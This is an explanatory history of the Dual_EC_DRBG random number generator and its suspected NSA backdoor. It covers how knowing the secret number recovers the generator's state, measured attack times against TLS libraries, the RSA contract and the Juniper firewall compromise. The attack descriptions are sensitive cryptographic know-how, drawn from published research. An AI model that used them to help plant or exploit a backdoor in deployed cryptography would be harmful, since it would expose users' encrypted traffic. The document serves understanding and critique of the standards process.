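A designer could learn *d* without solving any hard problem. NIST's *P* is the standard starting point of the curve, so the designer would pick a secret number *e* and publish *Q* = *eP*. *The basic back door*, a page on a website about the generator, explains that the designer then computes *d* as the inverse of *e*, the number for which *d* × *e* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number of points. On the small curve, *e* = 13 gives *d* = 3, since 3 × 13 = 39 = 2 × 19 + 1.

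### The attack at full size

On the real curve the attacker also has to guess the 16 missing bits. Only about half of the 2¹⁶ (65,536) possibilities are the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves about 32,000 candidates. He multiplies each candidate point by *d*, computes what the generator would produce next, and compares that with its actual output. An ordinary desktop computer can do this quickly.

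Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, tested the attack at Microsoft in 2007. They didn't know *d* for NIST's constants, so they replaced *Q* with a point they had generated from their own secret number. They used 30 bytes of output to list the candidates and two more bytes to check them, and reported that these 32 bytes identified the state in every experiment. With 32,000 candidates, at least one wrong candidate should pass a two-byte check by chance in about four runs out of ten, so they may have done only a few runs. Checking a few more bytes would remove the ambiguity.

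The attack takes little computation because the generator drops so few bits. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping half the bits, which would leave the attacker 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. NIST allowed software to output fewer bits per step but recommended the maximum for speed.

Some software also mixes extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request, which often defeated the attack on the 2006 version of the standard. The generator combined *s*′ with a hash of the extra data before multiplying by *P*. The attacker knew *s*′*P* but not *s*′, so he couldn't work out the result even if he guessed the extra data correctly. If the software asked for more than 30 bytes at once, the attack still worked using the first block, because the generator mixed in extra data only at the start of a request.

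In March 2007 NIST added a step that updates the state once more at the end of each request. The attacker can compute this updated state and then only has to guess the extra data. NIST said the step was meant to protect the latest random number if someone later stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues respond that the generator could have produced its output, mixed in the extra data and then updated the state, which would have been simpler and given the same protection without helping the attacker. The change helped anyone who knew *d*, but a designer who had never thought about *d* could also have made it.

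### Why testing cannot show whether anyone knows *d*

The number *d* exists whether or not anyone planted a backdoor, because the number of points on each of NIST's curves is prime, which makes every nonzero point a multiple of every other. Even an honest designer who picked *Q* at random would publish two points related by some *d*, but only someone who knows *d* can use it as a backdoor.

The algorithm and its output are the same whether or not the designer knows the number that links the two points. Suppose that, on the small curve, one designer secretly chose 3 as that number and another picked the same two points by chance. Given the same seed, their generators would produce the same numbers. An inspector could not tell which designer had built a generator by reading its code or running statistical tests on its output.

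NIST's product tests checked only that a generator gave the expected numbers for known inputs. A product that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG correctly would pass even if the algorithm had a backdoor. Products also had to use NIST's published points to get FIPS 140 certification, so a vendor who replaced them could lose the certificate.

Someone who knew *d* could prove it by publishing the number, which anyone could check with one multiplication, but nobody can prove that they don't know it. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, pointed out that NIST could not show that nobody knew *d*. He added that the generator would be fragile even if nobody knew it yet, because solving a single instance of the hard problem would expose every user of the same constants. A thief who copied *d* from its owner could expose them without solving the problem.

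### Verifiably random constants

NIST could have removed the doubt about *d* by choosing the points in a way that outsiders could check. In one such method, the designer publishes a seed, which can be any string of bits, and puts it through a hash function. A fixed procedure then turns the result into a point on the curve. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check the point. The designer cannot choose *d* first and work back to a seed, because hash functions are infeasible to reverse. Trying many seeds would not help, because the designer would not know *d* for any of the resulting points, and finding it would take about 2¹²⁸ steps each time.

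This makes the method more reliable for *Q* than for the elliptic curves. Felten worried in 2014 that the NSA might know of a rare weakness and try seeds until a weak curve came up. No particular *Q* is weak in that sense, so a designer who doesn't know *d* gains nothing from trying more seeds.

NIST's standard included an optional procedure, based on the hash function SHA-512, for users who wanted to generate their own points from seeds. Their software had to recompute the points from the seeds at startup and stop if they didn't match. But NIST did not apply the procedure to its own points or explain where they came from. It advised users to keep the published points, "to avoid using potentially weak points". John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, said in 2013 that as far as NIST knew, nobody had used alternative points.

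As another remedy, Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random *Q* for each copy of the generator, so that someone who learned *d* for one copy could not use it on the others.

### The bias in the output

Cryptographers had a reason to distrust the generator before they heard about *d*, because its output was not quite random. On the small curve, for example, the outputs can only be 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13 or 16, because no point has any of the other eight numbers below 17 as its x-coordinate. An observer who saw a long run of outputs without a 1 or 2 would suspect that they were not random.

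Real generators based on elliptic curves hide this pattern by discarding much of the x-coordinate. According to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Green, 2013), earlier designs kept between half and two-thirds of the bits. Dual_EC_DRBG kept 240 of 256, so some of the pattern survived.

Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, measured the bias in the generator's output. For each 240-bit output, they counted the points on the curve whose x-coordinate ended in those bits. The average count would be 65,536 for truly random bits, but it was about 65,537 for the generator's output, because outputs shared by more points come up slightly more often. The count normally varies by about 256 in either direction, so a test based on this difference could tell a single output from true randomness only 50.08% of the time, barely better than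 guessing. With 4,000 outputs, the success rate should rise to about 55%, and the analysis took two and a half hours on an ordinary computer.

The bias probably would not have hurt anyone directly. Brown and Gjøsteen (2007), in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90*, argued that it was harmless when software used the numbers as keys and nonces, though not when it used them to encrypt a stream of data. But a good generator should have no detectable bias, and cryptographers already knew how to avoid this one. The bias also weakened the case for using such a slow generator, which was that its security rested on a hard mathematical problem. NIST gave no proof of that, and Schoenmakers and Sidorenko's test could detect the bias without solving the problem.

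The bias and the backdoor are different flaws. Someone who knows nothing about *d* can detect the bias, and the attack would work just as well on output without any bias. But both are much more serious because the generator outputs so many bits of each point. Dropping many more bits would have hidden the pattern and left the attacker too many candidates to check. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko mentioned outputting 176 bits instead of 240, though they warned that this would not make the generator provably secure. The bias should have prompted NIST to ask why the generator revealed so much of each point. It is weak evidence of motive, since a careless designer might have made the same choice to save time.

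### The evidence that the NSA held the key

Shumow and Ferguson showed that whoever knows *d* can predict the generator's output. They did not claim that anyone knew *d*, and they said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Anyone who had chosen *Q* as a multiple of *P* could have kept *d* or thrown it away.

Records that came out later show that the NSA had the opportunity. In December 2013 slides quoted in *Where does Dual EC come from?*, Kelsey traced the points to "designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". In October 2004 he had asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". If that was literally true, someone at the NSA had, at least briefly, the information needed to calculate *d*. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected generating *Q* another way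 and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues, who reprint the exchange, find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for that.

The NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". That might protect them from outside tampering, but it doesn't show that the agency destroyed *d*. Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's protective side, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. He also said that nobody had met his challenge to make their own constants and carry out the attack in real life, but researchers had already done so on commercial software. His account of the agency's purpose is harder to check. The certification rule, however, made the option of choosing different points less useful than it sounds.

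Schneier was puzzled in 2007 because the backdoor seemed too obvious, and the generator too slow, for anyone to use the generator willingly. This was a reasonable argument against a deliberate plot, though it holds only if people stop using a generator once experts have criticized it.

Reporters found the most direct evidence of intent in Snowden's documents in 2013. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, wrote cautiously that the resulting news stories "suggest" the NSA intentionally put in a backdoor and used it. The documents and the history of the constants make it very likely that the agency kept *d*. But this conclusion depends on leaks, emails and the NSA's behavior, because *d* itself was still not public when Bernstein and colleagues wrote in 2015.

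## How the flawed generator became a standard despite warnings

At least two groups of cryptographers worked out how Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor before NIST published it in June 2006, and two more showed that its output was biased. Kelsey, one of the publication's two NIST authors, later acknowledged that both problems had come up while he and his colleagues were still writing it. Open review found the flaws, with some help from insiders, but NIST had no duty to act on the findings, and reviewers did not see the most important exchanges.

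### Drafting in the ANSI and ISO committees

NIST had good reason to write new guidance on random numbers, because the few generators it had approved had known design weaknesses, as Matthew Green explained in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*. Work on better ones had begun around 1998 in X9F1, a group that writes cryptographic standards for the financial industry under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body. Kelsey recalled in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the group made little progress early on and that the project became mainly a US government effort. Staff from NIST and the NSA did most of the work, with some help from their Canadian counterparts. The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG and a hash-based generator that NIST changed extensively, and NIST supplied the other two.

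Few academics took part, because ANSI membership is expensive enough that few universities join, and only national standards bodies can belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA took the generator to these two bodies first to avoid early review, though a simpler explanation in ANSI's case is that work on random numbers was already under way there. Either way, the academics who normally scrutinize NIST's proposals had no chance to see this one until the summer of 2004.

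By the summer of 2003, an ISO committee was well into its own standard, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft, and most of the about 150 comments were small corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document, which it said lacked depth. It offered a 153-page replacement taken from ANSI's draft, which it admitted was unfinished. The replacement included Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same points *P* and *Q* that NIST later published.

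ISO agreed and included the generator in its 2005 standard. Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover". They do not explain why the other countries agreed, but a committee given a long, detailed text may well have accepted it in good faith. The generator was already part of an international standard when NIST's own public comment period closed in February 2006.

### Warnings inside the committee, 2004–2005

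NIST gave outsiders their first look at the generator in July 2004, at a workshop on random numbers. It got special permission from ANSI to post the current draft online and took it down afterward. Several NSA employees attended, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented the generator, arguing that "increased assurance" made up for its slowness. The workshop papers did not identify a designer, so the audience had no particular reason to wonder what the NSA could do with the generator.

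The first clear warning sign inside NIST came that October, when Kelsey asked a question and Johnson replied that the NSA had rejected another way of generating *Q* and that he could not discuss it publicly. "I didn't catch why this was significant then," Kelsey wrote in 2014.

Others in the ANSI group understood the problem within months. In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company with many patents on elliptic-curve cryptography, filed a provisional patent application. They explained how whoever chose the points could predict the generator's output, and how to give that ability to "trusted law enforcement agents". They noted that a browser and a web server exchange random values unencrypted at the start of each connection, which gives an eavesdropper what they need. They described remedies, including deriving the points from random seeds.

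Brown and Vanstone apparently did not report any of this to ANSI. Brown said in 2014 that he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a March 2006 paper. When others publicized it more widely, he expected NIST and X9F1 to withdraw the points. Certicom also hoped to own the remedy, which may have made it less eager for the committee to adopt one for free.

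The Defense Department saw the application too. The US patent office sends inventions that might affect national security to the relevant agencies, which can recommend a secrecy order. It referred Certicom's application in the spring of 2005, and in February 2006 the department recommended against secrecy. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the backdoor by April 2005 at the latest, though the first reply they attribute to the NSA by name dates from April 2007. An agency with a backdoor to protect might still have avoided a secrecy order, because Certicom would have learned from one that it had found something important. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the generator, and hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

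Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same attack to the ANSI group in 2005, according to Kelsey. The group discussed the attack, but it "didn't seem like a real threat". The NSA answered that it wanted existing devices that used these points to get FIPS validation, and that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

Kostyuk and Landau, citing Kelsey's 2014 review for NIST, write that NIST should have asked whether anyone could corrupt the algorithm, but instead asked whether anyone had and found no evidence of it. A search was unlikely to find any, because the generator behaves the same whether or not someone holds the secret number.

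Kelsey thought the obvious remedy was to generate new points in a verifiable way and put them in the standard. The group decided against it because at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have recommended new points and still accepted the NSA's as a second option, which would have satisfied the agency's request for validation. Instead, NIST added the optional procedure for generating other points and advised against using it.

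ANSI's June 2004 draft already had the rule that denied FIPS validation to products using other points, and nobody changed it when the new procedure was added. Leaving it in place could have been an oversight, but it undid most of the NSA's concession.

### The public draft and the complaints about bias

NIST published its own draft on 16 December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. In March 2006, after the deadline, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent NIST a paper showing that the output was more biased than Johnson had acknowledged at the workshop. He conceded that the practical effect was modest. But he thought such flaws would be hard to accept even in a generator built from ordinary ciphers, and that one based on number theory should not have them at all. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko improved his attack in May and wrote that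 even with fewer output bits there would be "no reasons to use this generator".

NIST published the generator in June without reducing its bias. It had acted on comments that arrived from Matt Campagna of Pitney Bowes on 3 February and from Johnson on 31 March, and was still editing the document in May, so the missed deadline doesn't explain why it left the bias in. Kelsey later conceded that the bias violated NIST's own requirements for generators. Cutting the output sharply would have removed the bias and closed the backdoor.

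### Why the generator survived until 2013

Shumow and Ferguson made the backdoor public on 21 August 2007, in a short evening talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. On 11 September, ANSI approved its own standard containing the generator, *Random Number Generation* (2007). In November, Schneier advised people not to use Dual_EC_DRBG under any circumstances. NIST replied to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers and was therefore not withdrawing the algorithm, the same reasoning it had used in 2005. NIST revised the publication in January 2012 and kept the generator.

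One reason was that withdrawing the generator seemed unnecessary. Users had three faster generators to choose from, and most cryptographers assumed that nobody would pick the slow, suspicious one. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the public cryptographic community regarded it as "dead and gone" by the end of 2007. Thomas Ptacek, a security expert, admitted years later that he had told people online that no one would ever use it. But by 2013 NIST's list of validated products included dozens of commercial software libraries that offered it. If the critics had known that vendors were including it, they could have kept up the pressure on NIST.

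NIST also lacked staff who knew enough about elliptic curves to challenge the NSA. In an early draft of the ANSI text, Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" to check his explanation of why the generator was secure. He marked another passage "I'm really blowing smoke here." He was open about the gaps in his knowledge, and a larger team might have had someone who could fill them. But the only specialists available to him were the designers' colleagues or other members of the same small committee.

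The NSA's record probably made it easier to defer to the agency. It had stopped obstructing civilian encryption in the 1990s, and the unexplained tables in DES had turned out to be strong. Someone who remembered DES could reasonably have assumed that another unexplained choice also made the design stronger. But outsiders had been able to test the DES tables against new attacks, and they could not test *Q* that way.

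The fourth problem was that NIST could ignore criticism without explaining itself. According to Kelsey's slides of January 2015, each document's authors handled comments in their own way, and it was unclear where to send an attack found after the comment period. NIST's staff also had trouble finding old drafts, meeting minutes and internal analyses when they tried to reconstruct what had happened. Kelsey also blamed the committee's insularity, which led it to ignore or play down feedback, and the fact that one of the editors championed the generator and wanted existing products to comply.

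These causes reinforced one another. With more cryptographers, NIST might have recognized the danger in 2004, but the committee would still have had a vendor to accommodate. If NIST had been required to answer critics, it would have had to give Gjøsteen a reason for keeping the bias, and a good reason is hard to think of.

### What the September 2013 documents contain

On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on the SIGINT Enabling Project, an NSA program to influence the design of commercial products so that the agency could break into them. The NSA listed influencing "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies" among the program's aims. In its project description, which Green read from in the podcast debate *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024), the NSA wrote that the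 design changes would let it exploit a system while customers and other adversaries noticed no loss of security. This fits a backdoor that only its designer can use. The program cost about $250 million a year, but that covered far more than standards.

The published pages describe general aims and do not link any of the money to Dual_EC_DRBG. The public depends on the Times for that link. It reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness Microsoft's cryptographers found in 2007. The Times did not name the generator in its first article, although its description left little doubt about which one it meant, and it never released the memos.

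The Times quoted a few phrases from the documents. NSA staff had called their effort to get the standard through the international group "a challenge in finesse", and they wrote that the NSA eventually became the standard's sole editor. Bernstein and colleagues presume that the first phrase refers to the American intervention at ISO. The second probably does too, since the NIST publication named two NIST authors. The Times wrote that ISO adopted the standard after NIST did, though ISO adopted it first. The mistake is minor, but outsiders cannot read the documents and have to rely on journalists' summaries of them.

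The leak therefore supplies a motive and, as the Times reported it, comes close to an admission. It doesn't reveal who at the NSA chose the points, or whether the people who dealt with NIST, or anyone at NIST, knew about the backdoor. In 2014 one of NIST's outside reviewers, quoted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, found it hard to tell without the documents whether NIST had deliberately weakened the generator. Kelsey's unguarded notes and his question about *Q* suggest that he, at least, did not know about the backdoor.

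### How NIST and the NSA explained themselves

NIST reopened the publication for comment within days and stated that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". When it proposed removing the generator in April 2014, it wrote that the public had no confidence in the algorithm and that new points might have solved the problem, as Shumow and Ferguson had told the agency seven years earlier. Its June 2015 press release still referred only to concerns that the generator "might contain a weakness", according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Kelsey called the affair a disaster and said that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify the generator.

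Richard George, a former NSA official, said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use. He had assumed nobody else would want it, because it "looks ugly" and was very slow. According to Ptacek, George said the generator's points came from the agency's central source of random numbers, which also supplied nuclear command and control. This account could explain the request to NIST, but it does not explain why the United States pushed the same generator into an ISO standard, which the NSA did not need for FIPS validation. It is also hard to reconcile with the payment to the software company RSA Security that Reuters reported in December 2013.

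In January 2015, Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". He did not say whether the NSA had kept the secret number. He also wrote that members of X9F1 had raised the danger while developing the ANSI standard, and that the group had responded by adding a way to generate verifiable points. By his account, the NSA had reason to drop its support well before the 2007 talk.

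Justin Schuh, a former NSA employee, defended the agency in the podcast debate. He conceded that the generator looked like a backdoor but thought it was a blunder. In his experience, the NSA would rather let a capability go unused than have anyone expose it, so he argued that it would not have hidden a backdoor in a public standard and attached its own defensive staff to it. He also said the agency never explains its requests, harmless or not. Schuh had avoided reading the leaked documents and doubted they were authentic, so his argument rests on how the NSA usually behaves.

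Green answered that the usual way of making a point like *Q* also produces the matching secret number. He suggested that a small group inside the NSA might have designed the generator and told everyone else to trust its secret requirements. In that case, George and the staff who worked with NIST could have been sincere. This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than Schuh's, including his point about the defensive staff, but nobody has produced a document confirming it.

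### Open and closed parts of the process

| Step | Date | Who could see it and object |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI drafting | 1998–2007 | Paying members, and briefly the public in 2004 |
| ISO standard | 2003–2005 | National standards bodies |
| NIST workshop | July 2004 | Anyone interested |
| The NSA's reasons for its choice of points | 2004–2005 | Nobody outside the agency |
| NIST's public draft | December 2005 – February 2006 | Anyone, for six and a half weeks |
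| NIST's decisions on comments | 2006 | Its own staff and those they consulted |

Outsiders had enough information to find both flaws. The algorithm was public from the end of 2005, and Gjøsteen needed only about three months to show that the bias was worse than NIST had been told. But outsiders could not see that the NSA had designed the generator, that it had refused to explain the points, or that committee members had already raised the possibility of a backdoor. If cryptographers had known this, they would probably have objected much more strongly in 2006, when NIST could still have changed the text without disrupting many products.

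NIST could have stopped the standard in its published form by asking how it could show that whoever chose the generator's points was unable to predict the output. Asking this didn't require suspicion of the NSA or a deep understanding of elliptic curves. There was no satisfactory answer for the points the NSA supplied, so NIST would have had to generate new ones in public or drop the generator. Kelsey came close to asking this in October 2004, when he asked where *Q* came from, but no rule required NIST to have an answer before it published.

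## What the backdoor cost in security and in foreign trust

RSA Security made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in a widely sold product, and an intruder took over the copy in Juniper's firewalls. Most cryptographers had expected nobody to use the generator, in which case its backdoor would have done no technical harm. People also lost trust in other ciphers and curves that the NSA had designed, although nobody has publicly found a weakness in them.

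### RSA Security and the $10 million contract

Few software developers write their own encryption, and many used BSAFE, a library of ready-made code from RSA Security that ended up in thousands of commercial products. BSAFE used Dual_EC_DRBG to generate random numbers unless a developer chose another generator. The company says it chose this default in 2004, two years before NIST published the generator.

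Menn's *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Reuters, 2013) reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. According to Kostyuk and Landau, the money was for making the generator the default, and RSA's business staff, not its technologists, made the decision. The sum was small compared with the $250 million a year that the NSA later spent on influencing commercial products, but according to IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*, it was more than a third of what RSA's BSAFE division had earned in the previous year.

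Menn's main sources for the story were two people familiar with the contract. He also drew on dozens of current and former RSA employees. They blamed the company for agreeing to the deal but said NSA officials had misrepresented the agency's intentions, according to Channel Futures' *RSA Heatedly Denies Secret $10 Million NSA Deal*.

In its reply of 22 December 2013, reprinted in Legit Reviews' *RSA Press Release To Address Alleged NSA Relationship* (2013), RSA "categorically" denied having entered a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into BSAFE, and said that it had always been open about working with the NSA. A company that took the money without knowing about the backdoor could have issued the same denial. RSA could plausibly have been unaware of the backdoor in 2004, since the first public criticism came in 2006. That is much harder to believe after Shumow and Ferguson's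 talk in 2007. Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, notes that RSA dropped the default only after NIST turned against the generator in September 2013.

Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, gave another explanation at the company's annual conference in February 2014. He said that federal agencies and their suppliers made up a growing share of RSA's customers for encryption tools, and that the default helped the company meet government certification requirements. But NIST did not add the generator to its approved list until January 2007, and that list also included three faster generators. Certification could explain why RSA offered Dual_EC_DRBG, but it hardly explains why RSA made it the default. At least nine speakers withdrew over the affair from the conference, which normally drew more than 20,000 people, according to ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA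 Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014).

The contract may also have influenced the standard. The ANSI committee kept the NSA's points partly because at least one vendor had already built a product with them. If that vendor was RSA, as the 2004 date suggests, the NSA had paid for the product that the committee then felt it had to accommodate.

### How quickly an attacker could break real software

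Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested how well the backdoor worked against TLS. They examined four libraries: BSAFE for C and C++, BSAFE for Java, Windows's SChannel and OpenSSL. Like Shumow and Ferguson, they replaced NIST's *Q* with a point of their own, since they didn't know *d*. For the commercial products, they had to reverse-engineer the compiled code to find the constants. They then recorded connections and tried to decrypt them.

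The attack works best with a complete 30-byte block of the generator's output. When a TLS connection opens, the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, and usually a session identifier of up to 32 bytes. BSAFE for C takes both from the generator, one after the other, so the 60 bytes always include a full block. The attacker doesn't know where the block starts, so he has to try 30 positions and 65,536 values for the missing bits at each, about two million candidates.

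BSAFE for Java does not take its session identifier from the generator, so the attacker has only 28 bytes to work with and must guess four missing bytes instead of two, a total of about 4.3 billion candidates.

| Library | Was the generator the default? | Average time on one processor | Longest time on a 16-processor cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C and C++ | Yes | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |
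| BSAFE for Java | Yes | 11 hours | 64 minutes |
| SChannel (the faster of two attacks) | No | 10 hours | 63 minutes |
| OpenSSL, repaired, server's process number and request count known | No | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| OpenSSL, repaired, only request count known | No | 12 hours | 83 minutes |

Attack times for OpenSSL vary so much because the library mixes the time, a process number and a running count of requests into the generator's state. An attacker who also doesn't know the count needs even longer. For the other libraries, Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for one attack would cost no more than a dollar. The attacker can work from old recordings and usually needs only one side of the conversation. With some types of signature, decrypting a single connection also gives him the server's long-term signing key, which lets him impersonate the server.

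OpenSSL needed repair because a faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. The generator had still passed certification because the fault did not appear in test mode. Probably nobody had run the generator in the standard version of OpenSSL, though some vendors may have repaired their own copies.

The researchers also tried to count the web servers that used these libraries. Of the 21.8 million servers that responded to their scan, 720 carried a mark that the Java version of BSAFE leaves in its session identifiers. None carried the C version's mark, but that mark is off by default, so the scan could have missed servers using that version. About 2.7 million looked like Windows servers, which used Dual_EC_DRBG only if someone had selected it. In *Insight into the NSA's Weakening of Crypto Standards*, Menn calls RSA the only major company to adopt it as a default. The backdoor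 therefore probably exposed only a small part of the public web, but the scan could not detect BSAFE in equipment that did not act as a public web server.

BSAFE for Java also contained code for Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that would have made servers send more random bytes. According to the proposal, the US Defense Department had asked for it because the existing random values were too short. RSA had switched the code off in the version the researchers studied. When they switched it on, the server revealed enough output for a quick attack. They had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with the feature enabled, and the department's stated reason may have been sincere. But a designer who held *d* would have wanted exactly this change, and the researchers concluded that a backdoored generator is much more useful to an attacker who can also influence the software around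 it.

### Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that unknown attackers had added code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Organizations use such firewalls to connect their offices over the internet through encrypted virtual private networks (VPNs). Juniper released patches but explained little.

Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, took apart Juniper's ScreenOS software and found that attackers had put a backdoor into the password check, which let them log in as administrators. The attackers had also changed the constant *Q* in Dual_EC_DRBG, which ScreenOS used. This made it possible for someone who had only recorded VPN traffic to decrypt it.

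Juniper's product already contained a weak algorithm, so the attackers only had to replace a few constants. Customers would notice no difference in how the firewall worked.

The NSA had described its influence on commercial products as leaving them secure against everyone else. But in Juniper's case, changing *Q* created a new secret number and made any earlier one useless, so the intruder did not need to steal a secret or solve a hard mathematical problem. It is less clear whether anyone could read Juniper traffic before the change, since that depends on how Juniper got its original *Q* and whether someone kept the matching secret number.

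Kostyuk and Landau cite a September 2021 Bloomberg report that APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, changed the constants in 2012. Juniper had apparently used the generator at the Defense Department's request. If the date is right, the altered code went unannounced, and perhaps unnoticed, for about three years.

The claim that China was responsible is much weaker than the technical findings. Anyone with copies of the software can compare the constants, but the constants do not show who chose them. Kostyuk and Landau cite only Bloomberg for the attribution. They write that the change created a backdoor for "an unknown party", then name China as the listener in the next sentence. A China-linked group is a reasonable suspect, but outsiders cannot check the case against it.

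Kostyuk and Landau call the Juniper incident the worst that could have happened. It is the clearest case of a third party exploiting the generator, but some of the blame belongs to whatever let the intruders alter Juniper's code. With that access, they could have done serious damage without Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator gave them a way to read traffic silently, with a change small enough to escape notice. Analysts can tell from the code that decryption was possible, but not whose messages anyone read.

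### NIST's reputation in 2013 and the Simon and Speck ciphers

In September 2013 *Wired* described NIST as facing "a crisis of confidence", and the cryptographer Matthew Green suggested that his colleagues would have to "re-evaluate" their relationship with it. Niels Ferguson told NIST the following year that before the leaks it had the "international credibility to essentially set the cryptographic standards for the world". His remark implies that NIST had lost some of that credibility, but the later actions of foreign governments and engineers are better evidence of the loss than these comments.

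In 2005, ISO included Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard at the request of the United States. The NSA later asked ISO to standardize Simon and Speck, two ciphers that the NSA had designed. Kostyuk and Landau report that the agency repeatedly refused to explain why the designs were secure, and that this refusal eventually led to their rejection. Nobody had to show that the ciphers were weak. The delegations in effect asked the NSA for the explanation that NIST had failed to insist on in 2004.

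Russia had a similar experience at ISO with Kuznyechik, a cipher from a center belonging to the FSB, its main security agency. Cryptographers doubted Russia's account of how the designers had chosen the cipher's tables, and the cipher was later withdrawn from consideration. The similar outcomes for the two agencies suggest how far the NSA's standing had fallen. But the immediate cause of the NSA's rejection was its refusal to answer questions, and ISO might have rejected unexplained ciphers even without the scandal.

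### Suspicion of the NIST curves

The NSA had also produced the fifteen elliptic curves that NIST recommended to federal agencies in 1997, which spread widely in industry. In the mid-1990s researchers had found that certain types of curve were weak. The ANSI committee therefore wanted curves generated from random seeds, so that they were unlikely to belong to a weak type nobody had yet discovered.

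Hardly anyone complained about the curves for sixteen years. Bernstein and Lange gave a talk on their dangers a few months before the leaks, and after the leaks Schneier and others also questioned them. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes defended the curves in 2016. They argued that the process had been public, and that the curves came from the NSA's protective side at a time when it was pushing hard for secure products. Brian Snow, one of the two officials who generated the curves, later helped NIST run an open competition for AES. Koblitz and Menezes added that nobody had found a weakness in the curves, and Kostyuk and Landau said the same in 2022.

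The public-process argument is the weakest of these, because it does not address Felten's worry that the NSA had tried many seeds. The argument about the people involved is better, although the protective side later vouched for Dual_EC_DRBG too, after Snow had left his post there in 2002. The best evidence is the lack of any known attack after 25 years. A secret weakness would have to be common enough for the NSA to find by trying seeds, yet so obscure that no outside researcher had noticed it, which is possible but unlikely.

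The doubts still changed what engineers did, and a sound standard could now lose users because of who had made it. Standards groups began to consider replacing their recommended curves, and researchers at Microsoft developed a method for generating curves that would leave a designer no choices to abuse.

### The move to Curve25519

Engineers already had an alternative. Bernstein had proposed the elliptic curve Curve25519 in 2005 and published fast, working code for it. Google wanted a curve for key agreement in TLS and expected NIST to take about ten years, so it chose Curve25519 without first consulting NIST or the internet's research group on cryptography. Microsoft's researchers had prepared a competing proposal with a careful vetting process, but some members of the research group distrusted Microsoft because of its past behavior in internet standards. Microsoft's product teams then followed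 Google.

Google could have preferred Curve25519 for its speed and available code alone, so the curve's success is not clearly a direct result of the backdoor. Kostyuk and Landau stress both reasons, along with Google's wish not to wait for NIST. Suspicion of the older curves probably helped by making people willing to consider a replacement. The Microsoft episode also suggests that people judged more than the mathematics, since a company with strong researchers lost partly because of its reputation.

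### Why no rival to NIST arose

After the leaks, the European Union took up the idea of "technological sovereignty", meaning that Europe should use regulation and incentives to build its own privacy and security technology. But European leaders made little effort to create a rival to NIST, although Kostyuk and Landau say that European cryptographers had the expertise for one and do more and stronger work in applied cryptography than Americans.

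ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the obvious home for a European cryptographic standards body. Its original base in Crete was inconvenient for staff and visitors, and a researcher described the agency in those years as "fighting for its existence". In 2013 it moved a third of its staff to Athens and gained more money and recognition. But several senior European cryptographers told Kostyuk and Landau that Germany, France and Britain, then still an EU member, strongly opposed a joint effort on cryptographic standards. Germany and France had more expertise than ENISA and did not want to depend on it.

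China and Russia also have excellent cryptographers, but the two countries' surveillance laws make foreigners unwilling to adopt their standards. Large companies have money, but their competitors may doubt that they would choose standards fairly. The internet's research group on cryptography is good at approving ciphers that others have already examined. Kenny Paterson, a former co-chair of the group, said it could not run anything as complex as NIST's search for encryption that resists quantum computers.

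Kostyuk and Landau attribute NIST's survival partly to the lack of a competitor and partly to its own strengths, including the outside researchers who do much of the analysis and a federal market for the standards it approves. NIST also admitted its mistakes and changed its procedures.

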